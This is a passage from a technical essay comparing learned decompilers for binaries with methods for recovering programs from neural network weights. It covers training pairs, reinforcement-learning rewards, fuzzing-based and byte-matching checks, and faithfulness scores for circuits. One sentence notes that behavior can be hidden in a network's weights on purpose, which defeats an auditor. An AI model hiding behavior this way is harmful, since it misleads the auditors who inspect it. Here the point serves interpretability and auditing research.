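Obfuscation is more regular, however. OLLVM places the original blocks of a flattened function in a predictable position around the `switch`, which is how Quarkslab's analysts located them. Anyone with an obfuscator can also generate as many pairs of original and obfuscated programs as they like and train a model on them. Trained networks have recurring patterns too, such as induction heads, but researchers have to discover them in finished networks. Ordinary training doesn't start from a readable program, so it produces no pairs of programs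 and weights to learn from.

An analyst of an obfuscated binary also knows that a simpler version once existed, which gives the work a clear goal and often allows exact simplification. For example, after proving that an opaque predicate is always true, the analyst can delete the other branch without changing the program's behavior. When a pruned network is still complicated, the remaining parts could be clutter or essential, and there is no simpler original to compare them with. A later section considers the possibility that some networks have no short program to find.

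We therefore can't judge how hard a program is to recover by whether someone tried to hide it. An analyst can unflatten the deliberately disguised `digit_sum` in minutes, but researchers have not managed to break down the five layers that look up an athlete's sport, even though nobody tried to hide how they work. Theoretical work shows that people can also hide behavior in a network's weights on purpose, so an auditor who doesn't know how a network was trained can't assume that the unreadable parts are all accidental.

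## Training a model to do the decompiling

The rules in a conventional decompiler took decades to write. A learned decompiler gets its rules from examples, which are easy to produce because anyone with source code can compile it and keep both versions.

### Making the pairs

Developers usually collect C functions from public repositories, compile each one at several optimization levels, and store the result with the source. The compiled version, or pseudocode made from it, becomes the input $x$. The source becomes the target, a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each correct token more probable, given the input and the tokens before it, by minimizing

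$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) .$$

In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) started from ExeBench, the collection of GitHub functions mentioned in the previous section. They compiled the functions with GCC at O0 and O2, which gave them about 1.34 million pairs from binaries with symbols and about as many from stripped ones. Functions from real projects often don't compile alone because they use types and helper functions defined in other files. Shypula and colleagues therefore added the missing declarations to the targets, and the model learned to write them too.

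Most of the functions in such collections are small. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a collection called CID, in which about 95% of the samples have at most ten basic blocks. To get harder examples for the last stage of training, they grouped the functions by number of blocks and took the 1,000 longest from each group. They also removed functions that matched their test exercises. However, the exercises are public, so the language model they started from may already have been trained on them.

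### Assembly or pseudocode

A learned decompiler for `digit_sum` could read either the ten-line assembly listing or Ghidra's version with `param_1` and `uVar1`. To use the listing, the model has to learn that `msub` multiplies and subtracts, and it has to learn a different instruction set for each other processor family. Ghidra's pseudocode looks much the same for all of them. But a model that reads only pseudocode can't check the binary where Ghidra made a mistake.

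In tests by Kohli and colleagues, systems that read pseudocode recovered 36% of functions on average, while the three that read assembly recovered between 3% and 7%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of pseudocode, because the assembly models had trained on x86-64 and the test covered nine architectures. AutoDecompiler has a version for each kind of input, and the difference between them on x86-64 was much smaller. The 6.7-billion-parameter versions recovered 73% of functions from assembly and 79% from pseudocode.

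Models that read pseudocode also come to depend on the tools used to produce it. The largest AutoDecompiler was trained on code compiled with GCC and decompiled with IDA Pro, the commercial platform that includes Hex-Rays. Its re-executability on HumanEval fell from 98.7% to 75.2% when the test binaries came from Clang, and to 64.1% when the pseudocode came from Ghidra.

### From one attempt to several

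Katz and colleagues' 2018 recurrent network could translate only short snippets. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) describes the systems that followed. SLaDe, a transformer with 200 million parameters, translated whole functions from assembly to C. LLM4Decompile (2024), with models of 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, started from DeepSeek-Coder, a language model already trained on code. Its developers popularized running the recovered code to see whether it works. Their second series of models refined Ghidra's pseudocode instead of translating assembly.

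SK2Decompile, which uses separate models for structure and names, still gets its training examples automatically. A script parses the source and replaces every name with a placeholder, except the names of library functions and standard types. Tan and colleagues train the structure model to turn pseudocode into this placeholder version, and the naming model to turn the placeholder version into the original source. SK2Decompile was the first system to reach a re-executability of about 70% on HumanEval and 60% on MBPP.

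Most of these systems write one program and stop, although SLaDe writes several and uses test cases to choose among them. Several systems from 2026 test the program and then revise it. For example, AutoDecompiler had to recover a function that returns an array that starts with the function's input and increases by two at each entry. For the input 3, the first attempt returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7. After receiving the failed test, the model replaced `(i + 1) * 2 + size` with the correct expression, `i * 2 + a1`.

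AutoDecompiler learns to repair decompiled code through reinforcement learning. Each attempt gets a score of −1 if it doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes or runs too long, −0.3 if it gives wrong answers, and 1 if it passes all tests. Smaller rewards depend on how closely the code resembles the original source. The model gets up to three attempts per function, and training penalizes it for making an earlier version worse.

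The following table compares re-executability for systems that read pseudocode, averaged over four optimization levels. DeepSeek-V4 is a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek Harness is a coding agent that uses DeepSeek-V4, and DecLLM sends the model compiler errors and failed tests to fix.

| System | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---:|---:|
| SK2Decompile | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 72.0% | 60.7% |
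| DeepSeek Harness | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| DecLLM | 83.5% | 67.4% |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion parameters | 94.1% | 64.8% |
| AutoDecompiler, 30 billion parameters | 98.7% | 68.3% |

The systems differ much more on HumanEval than on MBPP, where the best score is less than nine points above SK2Decompile's. But the HumanEval differences are uncertain. HumanEval has 164 functions, and the DeepSeek systems' scores at each optimization level correspond to whole numbers of functions out of 164. Many of AutoDecompiler's and SK2Decompile's scores don't, so they probably come from smaller subsets. AutoDecompiler also receives the expected output for each test it fails. If the same tests determine its score, an analyst who has only the binary can't expect results this good.

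Agent4Decompile uses an off-the-shelf language model without further training. A fixed script checks the code and sends any problems to one of three prompts, for syntax, compilation or execution errors. Agent4Decompile recovered the most working functions in Kohli and colleagues' comparison of optimization levels, but its model can't choose its own tools. Kohli and colleagues found only one published system whose model can, Cao's (2026) agent for the firmware of small AVR microcontrollers, which tests its code in a simulator. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) describes a newer agent, SYMDEC, which can also request a symbolic comparison between its recompiled program and the original binary.

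Kohli and colleagues measured the effect of feedback separately by giving a general-purpose model one chance to fix its compiler errors. The share of working functions rose by about a quarter. But the model added defensive code to make its programs compile, and its gain in readability over Ghidra's pseudocode shrank by 18%.

### Choosing among a hundred programs

A language model can also write many different programs for the same binary, because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Mächtle and colleagues had LLM4Decompile write 100 programs per input and compared ways of choosing one. The best method that didn't run the programs was to pick the one with the lowest perplexity,

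$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\Big),$$

which is the one that the model considers most probable per token.

With pseudocode from HumanEval, at least one of the 100 programs passed the tests for 92.7% of inputs. The most probable program passed for 73.3%, and a program chosen at random from those that compiled passed for 68.2%. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that the model often produces a correct program and that finding it is harder.

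These percentages leave out inputs for which none of the 100 programs compiled. HumanEval lost only 22 of 656 inputs this way, but ExeBench lost 226 of 1,000 with pseudocode and 572 of 1,000 with assembly. Counting all of these as failures gives:

| Test set and input | A correct program among 100 | Most probable program correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, pseudocode | 90% | 71% |
| HumanEval, assembly | 78% | 54% |
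| ExeBench, pseudocode | 67% | 54% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 32% | 28% |

On HumanEval with pseudocode, the model's most probable program was wrong for 29% of inputs, but the model had also written a correct one for about two thirds of these. On ExeBench with assembly, the most probable program was wrong for 72% of inputs, and the model had written a correct one for only about one in sixteen of these. Mächtle and colleagues' conclusion therefore fits short exercises better than functions from real projects, where the model more often fails to write any correct program. Missing declarations may explain some of these failures. When Shypula and colleagues had Ghidra declare every function, type and global variable that its pseudocode uses, the share of ExeBench functions that worked rose from 34% to 80%.

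Mächtle and colleagues also report that the model ranked the correct next token first at 84.5% of positions and in its top five at 95.6%. But these ranks only measure how well the model predicts the original text, which a correct program doesn't have to match. On HumanEval, the assembly model ranked the correct token first more often than the pseudocode model (87.5% vs. 80.9%) but produced working programs for fewer functions.

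Shypula and colleagues choose among programs by comparing each one with the binary. Their example is a function that splits a number into two factors, returning 5 and 2 for 10. LLM4Decompile left out the test that the factors multiply to the original number, so its version returns 3 and 3. The program looks correct when read, but one can recompile it and check the result against the original machine code.

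Shypula and colleagues generated 32 programs for each of 1,000 stripped ExeBench functions compiled at O2. A single program was correct for 59.1% of the functions, and at least one of the 32 was correct for 88.3%. Picking the most probable program gave 64.2%, while picking the one whose machine code was closest to the original, byte for byte, gave 81.1%. They then trained a second language model to judge whether two pieces of assembly do the same thing, which raised the share to 83.9%. The same method raised LLM4Decompile from 24.0% to 73.5% without changing the model that wrote the programs. However, they assumed that the analyst has the compiler that produced the binary.

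Ghidra with full declarations reached 80.3% on the same functions, so using 32 programs and a second model made the output only slightly more likely to work. The larger benefit was code that resembled the original source much more closely than Ghidra's did.

### Decompilers trained on Tracr weights

The same method works for neural networks if one starts with the programs. Baker (2023), Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), and Langosco and colleagues (2024) all generated RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a model to recover each program from the weights.

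In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen generated a large dataset of such pairs. Their model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and most of the others with only a few errors. More than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, including many that didn't match them exactly.

Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this success partly to the simple form of Tracr's weights, in which each variable has its own coordinates. A trained network has little reason to use this layout, because many other sets of weights compute the same function. Leaving normalization aside, one can multiply every residual stream vector by any invertible matrix $R$ and compensate in the weights:

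$$E' = RE, \qquad P' = RP, \qquad W_Q' = W_Q R^{-1}, \qquad W_O' = R\,W_O ,$$

and similarly for the other matrices. The network gives the same outputs, but the numbers in its weights can look completely different. A decompiler trained on Tracr's output may have learned where Tracr usually puts a variable, and that knowledge is useless for a trained network.

One could multiply the weights of compiled models by random matrices during training, which takes almost no compute and keeps each program correct. But this doesn't add the backup heads, superposition and small leftover effects found in trained networks. Learned decompilers for binaries lose accuracy when the code comes from Clang instead of GCC, and compiled weights differ from trained weights much more than the output of those two compilers differs.

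Random RASP programs may also differ from the programs that networks learn, and researchers can't collect those learned programs until they can decompile networks. Binary decompilers don't have this problem because developers train them on code that people wrote for real use, and the binaries that analysts study come from similar code.

Size is another obstacle. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. If each took one token, they would fill a million-token context more than a hundred times.

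In 2026, Huang and colleagues turned trained transformers into short programs using the exact translation and pruning described earlier, without a learned decompiler.

### Where better pairs could come from

Some researchers have made compiled networks more like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a 2024 method to convert Tracr models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024) describes a way to obtain such networks by training an ordinary transformer to behave like a known program. When the researchers replace the output of one of its components with the value from a different input, the transformer has to give the answer the program would give after the same change. This yields weights from gradient descent with a known program, but each pair of program and weights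 requires training a network. There are also few sensible programs to start from. The paper on equivalent interpretations lists two public collections of RASP programs, one with 121 programs written by GPT-4 and another with 86.

Another possibility is to train small networks on tasks and then find out what they learned. Each network has to be examined, because two networks can solve the same task differently, as Huang and colleagues found for copying. Their pipeline could supply programs for a training set, but only for networks it can already decompile, and a program may disagree with its network on up to a tenth of inputs. A model trained on these pairs of networks and programs might be faster than the pipeline, but it would not necessarily succeed where the pipeline fails.

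Friedman and colleagues train constrained networks on data, and each trained network can be converted into an exact program. But the weights can only take forms that allow this conversion, so they don't look like ordinary weights either.

Rewards could reduce the need for pairs. A model could propose a RASP program for a network, run both on many inputs, and receive their match accuracy as its reward. This would be easier than testing binaries, because a network needs no missing libraries or special hardware. Match accuracy also gives partial credit, which matters because AutoDecompiler's training method learns from differences between attempts. It samples a group of attempts for each function and reinforces attempt $i$ in proportion to

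$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the $A_i$ are zero and the model learns nothing.

Before any training on decompilation, AutoDecompiler's smallest model recovered 4% of HumanEval functions in three attempts. Training on pairs raised this to 64%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 92%. The largest model started at 66%, presumably because it had already seen a lot of C and assembly. Language models have seen far less text about what the weights of particular networks compute.

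Liu and colleagues also removed AutoDecompiler's rewards one at a time in tests of their smallest assembly model on HumanEval. Re-executability fell from 73% to 65% without the reward for matching the source's syntax, and to 61% without the reward for matching how data flows between its variables. Both rewards require the original source, so neither has a counterpart for trained networks. A reward based only on match accuracy would score two programs equally if they gave the same answers, even if only one worked the way the network does.

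### Reading or guessing

A learned decompiler can sometimes get the right answer without working out what the binary's instructions do. For example, it can write a function called `digit_sum` from the name alone. Abualazm and colleagues tested this with Dart, a language used for mobile apps. Their model solved 42 of 154 tasks when given function names and similar clues, but only 7 when the clues were removed and the instructions and types were kept. In this single run on one kind of program, most of the model's success depended on information that a stripped binary might not contain.

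Shypula and colleagues found a smaller effect in C. Their model recovered 59.1% of stripped functions but only 53.8% of the same functions with symbols. They suggest that the model may rely too much on function names when it has them.

The same question arises for models that describe a network's activations in words. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, if a prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate, the trained model might have to use the activations to say how that model will speak. Researchers can easily write the correct answers because they know the prompt. But an answer describes what the network represents on one input, not the program in its weights. Researchers also lack a true description of everything the activations contain, so they mostly train on facts about the text.

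*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that models could do well on several existing tests without any access to the activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew rather than what the model being described knew. For example, if the activations show that a text is about Paris, the describing model can add from its own memory that Paris is in France.

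Better evidence that describing models read the activations comes from cases where the answer isn't in the input text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describing models on a wider range of questions and tested them on networks that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular knowledge or tendencies. The describing models could recover some of this information from the activations even when the input didn't mention it, so they can't have copied it from the text. They may still guess other details. To find out which details they read, researchers would have to change what the network knows and check whether the description changes with it.

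## Checking the recovered program against the original

Guesses are acceptable in a decompiler's output as long as somebody can catch the wrong ones. For binaries, there are five common checks, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | Errors that a pass rules out | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Broken syntax, undeclared names, conflicting types | Any wrong behavior |
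| It passes the supplied tests | Wrong results on those inputs | Wrong results on other inputs |
| It agrees with the original on generated inputs | Wrong results on a larger, more varied set | Wrong results on inputs the generator missed |
| It recompiles to the same bytes | Any change in behavior under the same compiler and settings | Misleading names and types |
| Someone proves it equivalent | Any change in behavior within the proof's assumptions | Misleading names and types |

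If the recovered program compiles to the same bytes as the original, that shows they behave the same way as conclusively as a proof would. The proof comes last because it can also confirm a correct program that compiles to different instructions.

Compiling is weak evidence that a recovered program matches the original. In the Dart experiments of Abualazm and colleagues, only 21% to 23% of the programs that compiled also passed their tests. FoxDec, one of the tools that Abusabha and Hwang review, has to produce code that compiles under several compilers, versions and optimization levels. That requirement is slightly stricter, but it still doesn't test what the code does.

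Shypula and colleagues applied three of the checks to the same stripped ExeBench functions, compiled at O2:

| System | Compiles | Passes tests | Same bytes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ghidra | 39.5% | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| Ghidra with full declarations | 92.8% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Their model, one attempt | 95.4% | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| Their model, closest of 32 attempts | 99.4% | 81.1% | 70.9% |

Judged by compilation, one attempt from the model beats Ghidra with declarations. Judged by the tests, Ghidra is 21 points ahead.

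### Two wrong versions of `decode6`

Earlier sections mentioned `decode6`, an ExeBench function that two learned decompilers got wrong in different ways. It converts an index into a column and a row on a grid that it divides into vertical bands. With clearer names, it reads:

```c
void decode6(long index, long width, long height, long *x, long *y) {
    long band = index / (6 * height);
    long last = (width - 4) / 6;       /* number of the final band */
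    long columns = 6;
    if (band >= last) {
        band = last;
        columns = width - 6 * last;    /* the final band may be narrower */
    }
    long rest = index - band * 6 * height;
    *x = 6 * band + rest % columns;
    *y = height - 1 - rest / columns;
}
```

For index 100, width 16 and height 8, a full band has 6 × 8 = 48 cells, so the index falls in band 2. This is the final band, which has 16 − 12 = 4 columns. The two full bands before it contain 96 cells, leaving a remainder of 4. The function returns x = 12 + 0 = 12 and y = 7 − 1 = 6.

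SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both the constant 6 and `columns`. Once that variable drops to 4, the formulas below it use a width of 4 columns for the earlier bands too. The rest becomes 100 − 2 × 4 × 8 = 36, and the function returns x = 8 + 0 = 8 and y = 7 − 9 = −2, a row that doesn't exist.

LLM4Decompile's version compares the index with `last * height * 6` instead of dividing. For a width of $10^{10}$ and a height of $10^9$, this product overflows to a negative number, so the function treats even index 0 as part of the final band and returns a row of about $-2 \times 10^{18}$ instead of 999,999,999.

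The versions recovered by SK2Decompile and LLM4Decompile both pass all ten tests that ExeBench supplies. When Liu and colleagues tried 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 and LLM4Decompile's on 66.

Ten passes are weak evidence even under ideal conditions. If a program is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, it passes ten independently drawn tests with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. This probability falls to 5% at

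$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26 .$$

If a program passes ten tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 26%, but only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. The two versions of `decode6` were wrong on 30% and 34% of the generated inputs. If the tests had come from the same source as those inputs, the versions would have had only a 2.8% and a 1.6% chance of passing all ten. But every argument in the supplied tests is between 0 and 124, and none of the tests reaches the final band.

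The 30% and 34% aren't error rates for ordinary use either, because the tool that generated the inputs searched for unusual cases, such as a grid ten billion columns wide.

### Generating inputs from the original

Liu and colleagues built that tool, Decompile-Diverge, because many functions have few or no tests. For each function, it writes a driver, a small program that turns raw bytes into arguments. A fuzzer called AFL++ then runs the original function on many mutated inputs and collects a set that covers as much of the function's code as possible. The set is complete before any decompiler's output runs, so it can't favor one decompiler.

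The tool inserts each decompiled function into the same driver, unchanged, and runs it on the same inputs. One build detects crashes and hangs. Another records the return value, the bytes the function wrote, and the program's global variables, and compares them with the original's. The comparison leaves out the heap, the stack and the registers because relinking a program may change their layout. A function counts as matching only if it agrees with the original on every input.

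The test inputs ran, on average, 98% of the lines in HumanEval functions, 90% in functions from GitHub libraries and 84% in functions with known vulnerabilities. Because the tool can miss errors but rarely reports false ones, the researchers treat the share of functions it finds to match as an upper limit on the share that actually do.

One study tested eight learned systems on 3,089 functions. Four rewrite a conventional decompiler's pseudocode, and three work from assembly. The eighth, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, was tested both ways, making nine configurations. Of 12,133 outputs that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input. Nova, an assembly-based model, had the highest rate, at 13% on HumanEval. In 77% of these failures, the program gave a different result without crashing, so nothing would have alerted a user.

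Among 15,379 outputs checked with both the generated inputs and the supplied tests, 3.9% failed only on the generated inputs and 1.2% failed only on the supplied tests, so an evaluator who has both should use both.

The differences were larger on functions from real projects. The table covers 291 functions from GitHub libraries and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The last column is for functions that no longer crash on the input that exposed the vulnerability.

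| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: matches | Crash gone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| DeGPT | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, from pseudocode | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
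| SK2Decompile | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

LLM4Decompile rewrites Ghidra's pseudocode. This raised the share of GitHub functions that compile from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that match the original on every input from 74% to 62%. The rewriting fixed 42 functions that had not matched before, but broke 77 that had. An evaluation that checked only whether functions compile would have ranked LLM4Decompile above Ghidra.

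Some systems scored so low that the test setup may be partly responsible. AutoDecompiler's assembly version passed most of HumanEval in its developers' own tests, but here it passed 1% and produced compilable code for only 7% of the GitHub functions. The setup inserts each system's output unchanged, which penalizes any system that declares a type or a parameter differently from the original.

### Vulnerabilities that disappeared

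A known vulnerability makes a good test because an input that triggers it and crashes the original should also crash an accurate decompilation. LLM4Decompile produced compilable code for 183 of the vulnerable functions, and 25 of these no longer crashed. When GLM-5.2 decompiled from assembly, 11 of 66 no longer crashed. No crashes disappeared in Ghidra's own output, and three disappeared in Hex-Rays's.

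Rewriting a function can remove a flaw in it. Suppose the original stores a message's length in an 8-bit variable, reserves that much memory, and then copies in the whole message. For a 300-byte message, the variable wraps around to 44, and the copy runs far past the reserved space. If a language model declares the length as an ordinary `int`, as most programmers would, the rewritten function reserves 300 bytes and works correctly. Adding the usual length check would also remove the flaw. Liu and colleagues traced the lost crashes to changes like these, in which the model had introduced a type width, a constant or a guard.

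Someone porting an old program might welcome such an accidental repair, but it hides the flaw from an auditor examining software that is still in use. Checking only for the crash isn't enough either, because 10 of LLM4Decompile's 183 functions still crashed as they should but gave a different result elsewhere.

### Recompiling to the same bytes

Decompile-Diverge builds the original function from source, so it can compare decompilers but doesn't help an analyst who has only a binary. The analyst could run the binary, but it rarely comes with tests, and running malware is risky. The analyst can instead compile the recovered source and compare the result with the binary, which requires neither tests nor running the program.

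Hobbyists use this method, called matching decompilation, to recreate the source code of classic video games, as GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* explains. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system that uses coding agents for such projects. The system reports where the first mismatch occurs and accepts a change only if the match measurably improves.

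*Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for matching source code when a binary is optimized and its compiler and settings are unknown. A small language model proposes source code and a compiler configuration. Echo compiles the proposal and counts the edits needed to turn the resulting assembly into the target. If no proposal matches, Echo passes the differences to a set of rewriting rules and a second trained model, and finally to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6.

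The bytes of a correct function can differ slightly from the original's because the addresses in them depend on where the linker placed everything else. Echo therefore replaces addresses with symbols before comparing the two, but keeps the instructions, the constants and the identity of each called function.

A mismatch often points to the error. In one example, the original binary loads a character with `movzbl`, which fills the upper bits with zeros, while the recompiled code uses `movsbq`, which copies the sign bit into them. The recovered source should have declared the character as unsigned. In another example, only some large constants differ. They come from a trick that uses multiplication to test divisibility, similar to the one for division described earlier. Working backward from the constants in the original shows that it tests for multiples of 11 and 13, where the model had written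 3 and 5.

Echo produced 2.43 times as many exact matches as the next best system, GPT-5.6 reading only the assembly. Its advantage on behavioral tests was only about 1.2 times, so many of GPT-5.6's programs probably worked but compiled to different instructions. Adding Ghidra's pseudocode to GPT-5.6's input made exact matches much rarer and, on average, didn't improve behavioral test results. Bi and colleagues suggest that the pseudocode can steer the model toward wrong behavior and toward loops and branches that don't compile back to the target.

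Near misses are useful too. Among about 30,000 of Echo's proposals, those closer to the target generally passed their tests more often. The researchers also mark the regions of a function where the assembly matches and trust them. This seems reasonable for the instructions themselves, but a matching region may still receive values from a part of the function that is wrong.

Even an exact match may not reveal whether the original declared two integers as a structure or an array, since both can compile to the same code. It also doesn't confirm names, because Echo removes them before comparing. A match guarantees the same behavior only for the compiler and settings that produced it. If the recovered C relies on undefined behavior, another compiler may produce a program that behaves differently.

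### Proving equivalence

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but a proof may be easy for particular pairs. The function `digit_sum` has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. `decode6` takes three 64-bit arguments, so it has $2^{192}$ possible inputs and needs a different method.

An analyst can run both programs with symbols in place of the inputs and have a solver look for input values on which the results differ. D-Helix, a tool that Liu and colleagues mention, compares original and recompiled binaries in a related way. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the programs are equivalent on the paths it examined. Loops are the main difficulty, because the number of iterations may depend on the input. The analyst then has to limit that number or find a property that stays true in every iteration.

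### What 90% match accuracy establishes

For networks, match accuracy is a version of the third check. Huang and colleagues ran each extracted program and its network on random inputs of up to 150 symbols and accepted programs that agreed on at least 90%. This standard is more lenient than the one for binaries. Decompile-Diverge counts a function as diverging after a single mismatch, so it would reject a program with 95% match accuracy.

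The standard is stricter for tasks with long outputs, because one wrong symbol makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If a task has 50 scored positions and errors are independent, the recovered program must match about 99.8% of symbols to match on 90% of inputs.

A program that passes should agree with the network on roughly nine out of ten new inputs, if they come from the same random source. That figure doesn't show how the disagreements are distributed. A program for finding the most frequent letter could fail on every string that starts with *q* and still be wrong on only about 4% of random inputs. The test also doesn't cover kinds of input that the random source almost never produces, such as the same letter a hundred times in a row. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the program computes its answers the way the network does.

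For small vocabularies, researchers could do better than random sampling by testing every short string. Opening and closing brackets form only 2,097,150 strings of 1 to 20 symbols, so a computer could run the bracket program and its network on all of them. If every output matched, that would prove the two agree at those lengths.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, usually report a faithfulness score. They keep the circuit, replace the output of everything else, and check how much of the behavior survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version:

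$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\emptyset)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\emptyset)]} .$$

Here $m$ measures the behavior, for instance by how strongly the network prefers the right answer. $M$ is the intact network, $C$ is the circuit with everything else replaced, and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything replaced. If these score 5, 4.2 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 0.8. A companion score, completeness, measures whether the behavior disappears when the circuit itself is replaced.

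Definitions of faithfulness vary a lot and are often ad hoc, according to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *MIB* splits faithfulness into two measures. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits whose performance stays close to the network's. A circuit that outperforms the network therefore gains on the first measure and loses on the second. Someone decompiling a network to find its mistakes would want the second measure.

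The score also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared three common choices: zeros, average activations, and activations from a different prompt. They swapped some components of published circuits for others to get many circuits of the same size, and scored pairs of them. Then they checked which circuit in each pair gave better answers on new prompts. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a year range with a later year. With activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit with the better score was on average 26 percentage points less accurate in those pairs.

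Zeros weren't always the worst choice. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, zeros misranked 19.5% of pairs and averages misranked 24.7%. The comparison of the three methods isn't neutral, because the check on new prompts also replaced the rest of the network, always with activations from other prompts. Even when the score used activations from other prompts too, it misranked some pairs in all 14 tasks, and it misranked 13% to 24% of pairs among circuits found by four automated search methods.

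Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the unusual inputs that a circuit's components receive when the rest of the network is removed. When they restored selected signals from the intact network in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the replacement values, even if it doesn't reflect how the network normally works.

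Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Disabling the responsible attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition every time, whether the researchers replaced their outputs with zeros, averages or values from a matched prompt. An effect this complete is easy to measure with any of the three.

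The circuit a search finds can also depend on the inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had language models copy a token from earlier in a sequence and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search found larger circuits for rare tokens than for common ones. Yet connections found only in the circuit for one frequency group also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also found different circuits. The researchers conclude that a search returns one of many interchangeable circuits, so finding two different circuits doesn't prove that the network works differently in each case.

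Many evaluations inflate a circuit's score by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, even though the circuit consists of only particular connections. This shortcut has raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It is a little like testing a decompiled function while the original code still performs part of the computation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this situation: a network has non-unique circuits for a task if two different circuits both preserve its performance to within a chosen tolerance. Structural differences can disappear when programs are extracted instead of circuits. For example, the one-layer and four-layer networks that found the most frequent letter gave equivalent three-line programs.

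### What a checker can do with a network

In most respects, networks are easier to test than binaries. Anyone with the weights can run the network on as many inputs as their compute allows. A fuzzer wouldn't help much, since an ordinary transformer has no untried branches to reach. But a network has gradients, which show how a small change to its activations would affect the output. A checker can use them to choose token substitutions likely to make the network and the extracted program disagree, instead of relying on random inputs.

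Interventions can also test intermediate steps. In the program that copies a string, the variable `a1` stores the symbol before each position. A researcher can change that symbol in the program, make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and check whether both continue with the same wrong symbol. A program that gets the right answers through different steps than the network should fail this test on some inputs. Disabling an attention head in both would also show whether pruning had removed a backup for that head.

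A program recovered from a network can't be checked by recompiling it and comparing bytes, as a decompiled binary can. The weights that Tracr compiles from a RASP program would look nothing like the trained ones. Training a new network doesn't help either, because a different random starting point gives different weights even if the network learns the same program. The closest substitute for an exact match is the equivalence theorem for D-RASP, but it covers only the program before pruning.

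### Marking what the decompiler could not recover

No check catches everything, so it matters whether the output shows where errors are likely. The Hex-Rays output `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` shows that the program reads four bytes at offset 40, but not what they mean. To turn this into something like `item->count`, a language model has to supply a field and a type that aren't in the binary.

Liu and colleagues counted how often this happens. The systems that rewrite pseudocode, except DeGPT, removed 40% to 98% of such placeholders. On GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of outputs with an added field, type or function call diverged from the original, compared with 20% of outputs without one. The gap remained among functions of similar length. Difficult functions may lead to both additions and other errors, so the additions may not explain the whole gap. In a manual check, most additions renamed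 or replaced something real, for instance by calling a standard library function where the project had its own wrapper.

DeGPT, which edits the pseudocode in place, removed only 16% of the placeholders. In this study it ran on a Qwen model, which was newer than the model its developers had used, and it diverged on 5% of the GitHub functions, compared with 28% for LLM4Decompile. Its output was less readable and kept many of Ghidra's artificial names, but a reader could see which parts needed checking.

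Some network decompilers already mark the parts they leave unexplained. In D-RASP's sorting program, the `select` matrix and the MLP are left as learned objects, so the reader knows that the library had no match for them. Bushnaq and colleagues keep whatever their pieces of weights don't explain as a separate remainder $\Delta$.

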